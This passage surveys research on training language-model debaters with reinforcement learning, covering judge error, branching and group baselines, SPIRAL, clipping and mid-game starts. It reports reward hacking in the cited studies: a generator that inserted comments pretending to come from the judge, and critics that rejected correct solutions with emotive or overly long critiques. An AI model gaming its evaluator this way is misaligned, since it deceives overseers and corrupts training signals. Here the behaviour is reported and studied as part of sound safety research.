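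The second term is sampling noise, whose standard error falls from 0.05 after 100 debates to 0.005 after 10,000. The first term is judge error, which stays at 0.36 however many debates are played. With more debates, the debater only learns more precisely how well the false argument works. Measuring exploitability doesn't reveal the problem either, because exploitability is defined using the judge's actual verdicts. Two debaters could reach an exact equilibrium in which both make the false argument.

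Some mistakes by the judge behave like noise. If the judge reverses a random 20% of verdicts, regardless of what the debaters said, the difference between a good and a bad statement shrinks to 60% of its size but keeps its sign. The equilibria stay the same, but the debaters need roughly 2.8 times as many debates to detect a given difference.

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for bias. This helps if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 78% of the time. But if each falls for a false argument 60% of the time, the majority falls for it 65% of the time. For such an argument, better instructions or training would help more than extra votes.

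Lechner and colleagues study cooperating debaters that don't know the judge's rule and try to work out the right answers from its verdicts. Let $d$ be the most mistakes that the best deterministic method can make when the judge is always right. They prove that, for some sets of possible rules, $k$ wrong verdicts can force any method to make on the order of $dk$ mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round except for $k$ errors, the number of mistakes exceeds $k$ only by a term that grows more slowly than $k$. The debaters never see the correct answer, so they can't tell a wrong verdict from a sign that they have misunderstood the rule. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomized method, based on majority votes, that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average. If the judge errs in a fixed share of debates, this bound grows in proportion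 to the number of debates, so it doesn't guarantee that the debaters' error rate ever falls to the judge's.

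## How language models are trained on the final result of a debate or game

Several teams have trained language models on debates and games that give a result only at the end. Their methods estimate a statement's value from results under the current policy, without dividing by a reach probability. The methods differ mainly in what they compare those results with.

### Two speeches from the same point

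Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used reinforcement learning to train Anthropic's model Claude for single-turn debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report that Radhakrishnan found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael's debaters, based on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, argued about short stories that the judge could read only in quotations. One debater defended the correct answer to a question and the other a plausible wrong one. Each made an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a reply. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on earlier verdicts, mostly to make its stated confidence more reliable.

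In each training debate, one debater is the target. The program samples two openings from it, and then two replies after each opening, which gives four complete transcripts. The judge gives its confidence in the target's answer for each transcript. A reply's score is the confidence for its transcript, and an opening's score is the average confidence for the two transcripts that contain it. If the confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 after one opening and 0.5 and 0.3 after the other, the openings score 0.7 and 0.4.

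The target learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two responses more likely. Ordinary DPO uses only the information about which response is better. Arnesen and colleagues also use the size of the difference. If two speeches have scores $r_0$ and $r_1$, they train the model to prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(r_0-r_1)}}.$$

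This is 0.89 for the two openings above but 0.53 for scores of 0.51 and 0.49, so the model learns almost no preference from a near tie.

Branching resembles external sampling in that both have to return to an earlier point in the game. This is easy here because the judge is a program and the whole position is a stored transcript. But external sampling tries all of a player's moves, whereas branching tries only two moves sampled from the current policy. If a debater makes the decisive objection once in 20 attempts, a pair of samples contains it only about one time in ten.

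After training, the debater's win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, they found no clear link between its skill and the judge's accuracy. But the debates were a weak test of learning over several turns, because judges were just as accurate when each side made only one speech.

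### Several continuations from one random turn

Branching at every turn of a long debate takes a lot of computation. With two options at each of 20 turns, it would require more than a million transcripts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by branching at only one turn, chosen at random. The program plays the debate once up to that turn, samples several responses there, and plays each continuation once to the end. Only the responses at the chosen turn affect the update.

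Balanced CFR also plays a separate game for each turn it updates, but it reaches that turn with a balanced exploration policy, while Kenton and colleagues use the current policy. Their method therefore trains equally on each turn of the debate, but doesn't visit rare positions any more often.

The debates were about competition-style mathematics problems. A generator wrote a solution and a critic argued that it was wrong. One model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles, and a weaker model that stayed fixed during training acted as judge. The judge voted eight times on each transcript, and the generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour. If the judge accepts a solution 75% of the time, averaging eight votes reduces the reward's variance from 0.19 to 0.02, but it doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors.

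The baseline, a generator trained on the same judge's votes without a critic, learned to exploit the judge, for example by adding comments that pretended to come from the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The two-point difference between training with and without a critic comes from pooling debate runs with different settings, and the paper overstates its reliability by treating several solutions to the same problem as independent.

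The stable accuracy also depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won on almost all problems by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to favour.

### Comparing debates on the same question

Another way to judge a result is to compare it with the results of other debates on the same question. If a group contains $n$ independent debates and the result for a role in debate $i$ is $r_i$, subtracting the group average gives

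$$r_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n r_j=\frac{n-1}{n}\,(r_i-\bar r_{-i}),$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the other debates. A baseline should not depend on the move it evaluates, and the group average breaks this rule because it includes $r_i$. The formula shows why this is harmless for the policy gradient: it only shrinks the estimate by a constant factor. In a group of eight, the noise in the average of the other seven adds one seventh to the variance that an exact baseline for the question would leave.

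Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) use such groups in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, with separate ones for the proposer of a solution and its critic. All proposers in a group face the same question, but the critics may face different solutions. If half the solutions are wrong, and the critic wins 90% of the time against wrong ones and 20% against correct ones, the variance of its results is 0.25 across the group but only 0.125 on average among critics of the same solution. Kenton and colleagues give all critics in a comparison the same solution, which removes the extra variance.

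In experiments by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In four-turn debates, it would first agree with the proposer and then call the solution incorrect in its final statement. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker of two judges, the proposer learned more than one trained without a critic, but less than one trained on the correct answers. Wells and colleagues ran each setup only once.

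Rejecting nearly everything also wastes training data. If each of eight proposals has a 5% chance of winning, all eight lose in 66% of groups. Every result then equals the group average, so the proposer learns nothing from those debates. Accuracy probably kept rising because correct solutions still won somewhat more often than incorrect ones.

### Whether a trained critic helps

Better estimates of the reward are of little use if the critic doesn't improve the reward itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic does this, without training any models. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, a critic improved the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 percentage points, and in the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing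 wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Further rebuttals had no measurable effect.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) imitates training by sampling. For each question, the program samples 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge scores every complete branch, and the program works backwards from the scores, shifting each player's choices towards the statements that do best. This is similar to a full pass over a small game tree and needs no importance weights. But it required about 52,500 model calls per question, costing around $500, and the number of calls grows exponentially with the length of the debate.

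Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Selecting stronger critiques as well had no clear benefit, though the experiment was too noisy to rule out a small one. The method can't select a critique that isn't in the sample. If the model produces a particular critique once in 1,000 attempts, it will appear among 50 samples only about 5% of the time.

Other experiments with competitive training have been less encouraging. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) reports no net gain over a non-competitive baseline. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested the prover-estimator rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues with language models and reinforcement learning. They report misaligned incentives, even though the rewards were designed to follow the theory.

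### One average for each game and role

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on games instead of debates. A single model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. It writes out its reasoning before each move and receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a defeat at the end. For each game and role, the program keeps a running average $b$ of the results. After a game with result $R$, it computes

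$$b\leftarrow0.95\,b+0.05\,R,\qquad \hat A=R-b,$$

and uses $\hat A$ to update every response the player gave in that game. The program updates the average before subtracting it, but this only multiplies the difference between the result and the old average by 0.95.

Each player needs its own average reward because in a zero-sum game a shared average would stay close to zero, and subtracting it would have almost no effect. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, its average is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. After each player's average is subtracted, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second.

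The role average is a much cruder baseline than those of VR-MCCFR, which predict a value for each move at each information set. It corrects only for the advantage of playing a particular side, not for the current position, and a brilliant move and a blunder in the same game still get the same credit. In the example, it reduces the average squared result from 1 to 0.84, but it wouldn't reduce it if both sides won equally often. However, a crude baseline does less harm here than in outcome sampling, because no large importance weight multiplies the remaining noise.

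Leaving out the role averages nevertheless had a large effect on training. The model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none. Its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. The size of the gradients varied erratically and then dropped almost to zero after step 200, while with the averages it stayed at around 0.1. The gradients were near zero because the policy had collapsed and hardly varied its responses, not because noise had been successfully reduced.

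Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to high variance, but this may not be the whole explanation, because removing the baseline in the example above raises the average squared result by only about a fifth. Without a baseline, most updates for a role that usually loses make its responses, including their reasoning, less likely. These effects would cancel out on average, but they could still damage a shared network over a limited number of noisy updates. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

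Training on all three games with the averages raised a four-billion-parameter model's mean score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score to 39.7%.

Methods that branch at a turn give more specific credit than SPIRAL because they compare different moves from the same position. Fan and Farina instead use a critic to assign credit to individual moves, through Q-boosting, but they tested this on board and card games without language models.

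### Clipping and implicit exploration

SPIRAL uses each batch of games for two rounds of updates. By the second round, the policy is no longer the one that played the games, so a probability ratio corrects for the difference. If the new policy's probability for a response or word fragment is $w$ times the old one's, the usual clipped objective is

$$\min\bigl(w\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(w,0.8,1.2)\,\hat A\bigr).$$

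The clip function raises ratios below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers ratios above 1.2 to 1.2. Once the probability has grown by 20% after a good result, or fallen by 20% after a bad one, the objective stops rewarding further change in that direction. Like implicit exploration, clipping limits the effect of a few samples but introduces some bias.

However, the two methods treat rare moves differently. Implicit exploration starts with an estimate that corrects for a move's rarity, then reduces that correction. Clipping has no such correction to reduce, because its ratio compares only two recent policies and starts at 1 whether the move has a probability of one half or one in 8,000.

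Clipping can also limit how quickly rare moves become more likely. Under the 20% limit, a good result can raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but it can raise a probability of 0.01 only to 0.012. Implicit exploration instead makes rare moves look more attractive, and it has a high-probability guarantee that clipping lacks.

Language-model training commonly gives each word fragment its own ratio, which adds another source of bias. If every fragment in a 100-fragment response becomes 5% more likely, each ratio is well within the limit, but the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely. Using separate ratios avoids such a large weight, but it no longer corrects exactly for the change in policy.

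### Starting in the middle of a game

None of these baselines helps a debater find a rebuttal it hardly ever tries. Starting some training games from later positions can help, because the debater doesn't have to find the whole sequence of moves by chance. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, start a share $\beta$ of games from positions recorded in skilled play. The recorded play doesn't have to be optimal, but it must include the positions that matter.

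In the earlier example, a reviewer reaches the third of three necessary questions once in 400 debates, and then asks it with probability 1/20. If 10% of debates start just before that question, the reviewer completes the rebuttal about once in 200 debates instead of once in 8,000. After learning to ask the last question, it could train on the earlier ones in the same way. Kenton and colleagues' method differs mainly in that it starts its branches from current play, so it rarely reaches these positions.

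Starting training games from recorded positions can distort a game with hidden information. Suppose an information set contains two positions that are equally likely in normal play. A risky move wins 80% of the time in one and 30% in the other, while a safe move wins 60% of the time in both. The risky move wins 55% of the time on average, so the safe move is better. But if 90% of the recorded starts come from the first position, the risky move wins 75% of training games and looks better. In CFR terms, the frequencies of positions in the recorded data have replaced the probabilities that chance and the opponent contribute to counterfactual values.

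Lanier and colleagues reduce this bias by giving the network an input that shows whether a game began normally or from a recorded position. The network can then learn a different policy for each case, while still using what it learns about play in both. They use the policy for normal starts in evaluation. The bias should be smaller in a debate where both sides see the whole transcript and the judge never changes. It could return if the debaters have private notes, since recorded starts might change which notes go with a particular transcript.

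The experiments used versions of Kuhn poker and Goofspiel in which players walk across a grid to make each move. This makes the games long and hard to explore, but a program can still convert a learned policy into one for the original small game and compute its exploitability. With the same computation, starting games from recorded positions led to lower exploitability in games that were hard to explore. It is not yet known whether transcripts of human debates would cover enough useful positions for language models.

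### What the studies measured

The language-model studies report win rates and accuracy, while Lanier and colleagues measure exploitability in small games.

| Study | Source of a statement's estimated worth | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Judge's average confidence over the branches containing it | Win rate, judge accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Share of eight votes after one continuation | Solution accuracy, judge accuracy, win rates between versions |
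| Wells and colleagues | Reward compared with other debates on the question | Solution accuracy, judge accuracy |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Game result minus the average for that game and role | Win rate, reasoning scores, size of gradients |
| Lanier and colleagues | Results of games that may start midway | Exploitability |

Win rates between versions of the same model can fail to reveal serious weaknesses. SPIRAL's model won between 50% and 53% of games against versions from 16 training steps earlier, which could mean small, steady improvement or none. Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by playing each version against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. They found none, and both roles seemed to stop improving before the middle of the run. But if no version has discovered which questions the reviewer fails to ask, these comparisons won't reveal them either.

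Researchers cannot compute exploitability exactly for debates in free text, but they could estimate a lower bound by freezing one debater, training a new opponent against it and measuring how much more often the new opponent wins than the old one did. In a similar experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, training against a fixed version of a different model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised the learner's win rate from 0% to 62.5%, which shows how far a learner can adapt to one opponent. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a fixed generator, but rewarded it for leading the judge to the truth instead of for winning. Even a critic trained to win would give only a lower bound, because it might miss a rare rebuttal.
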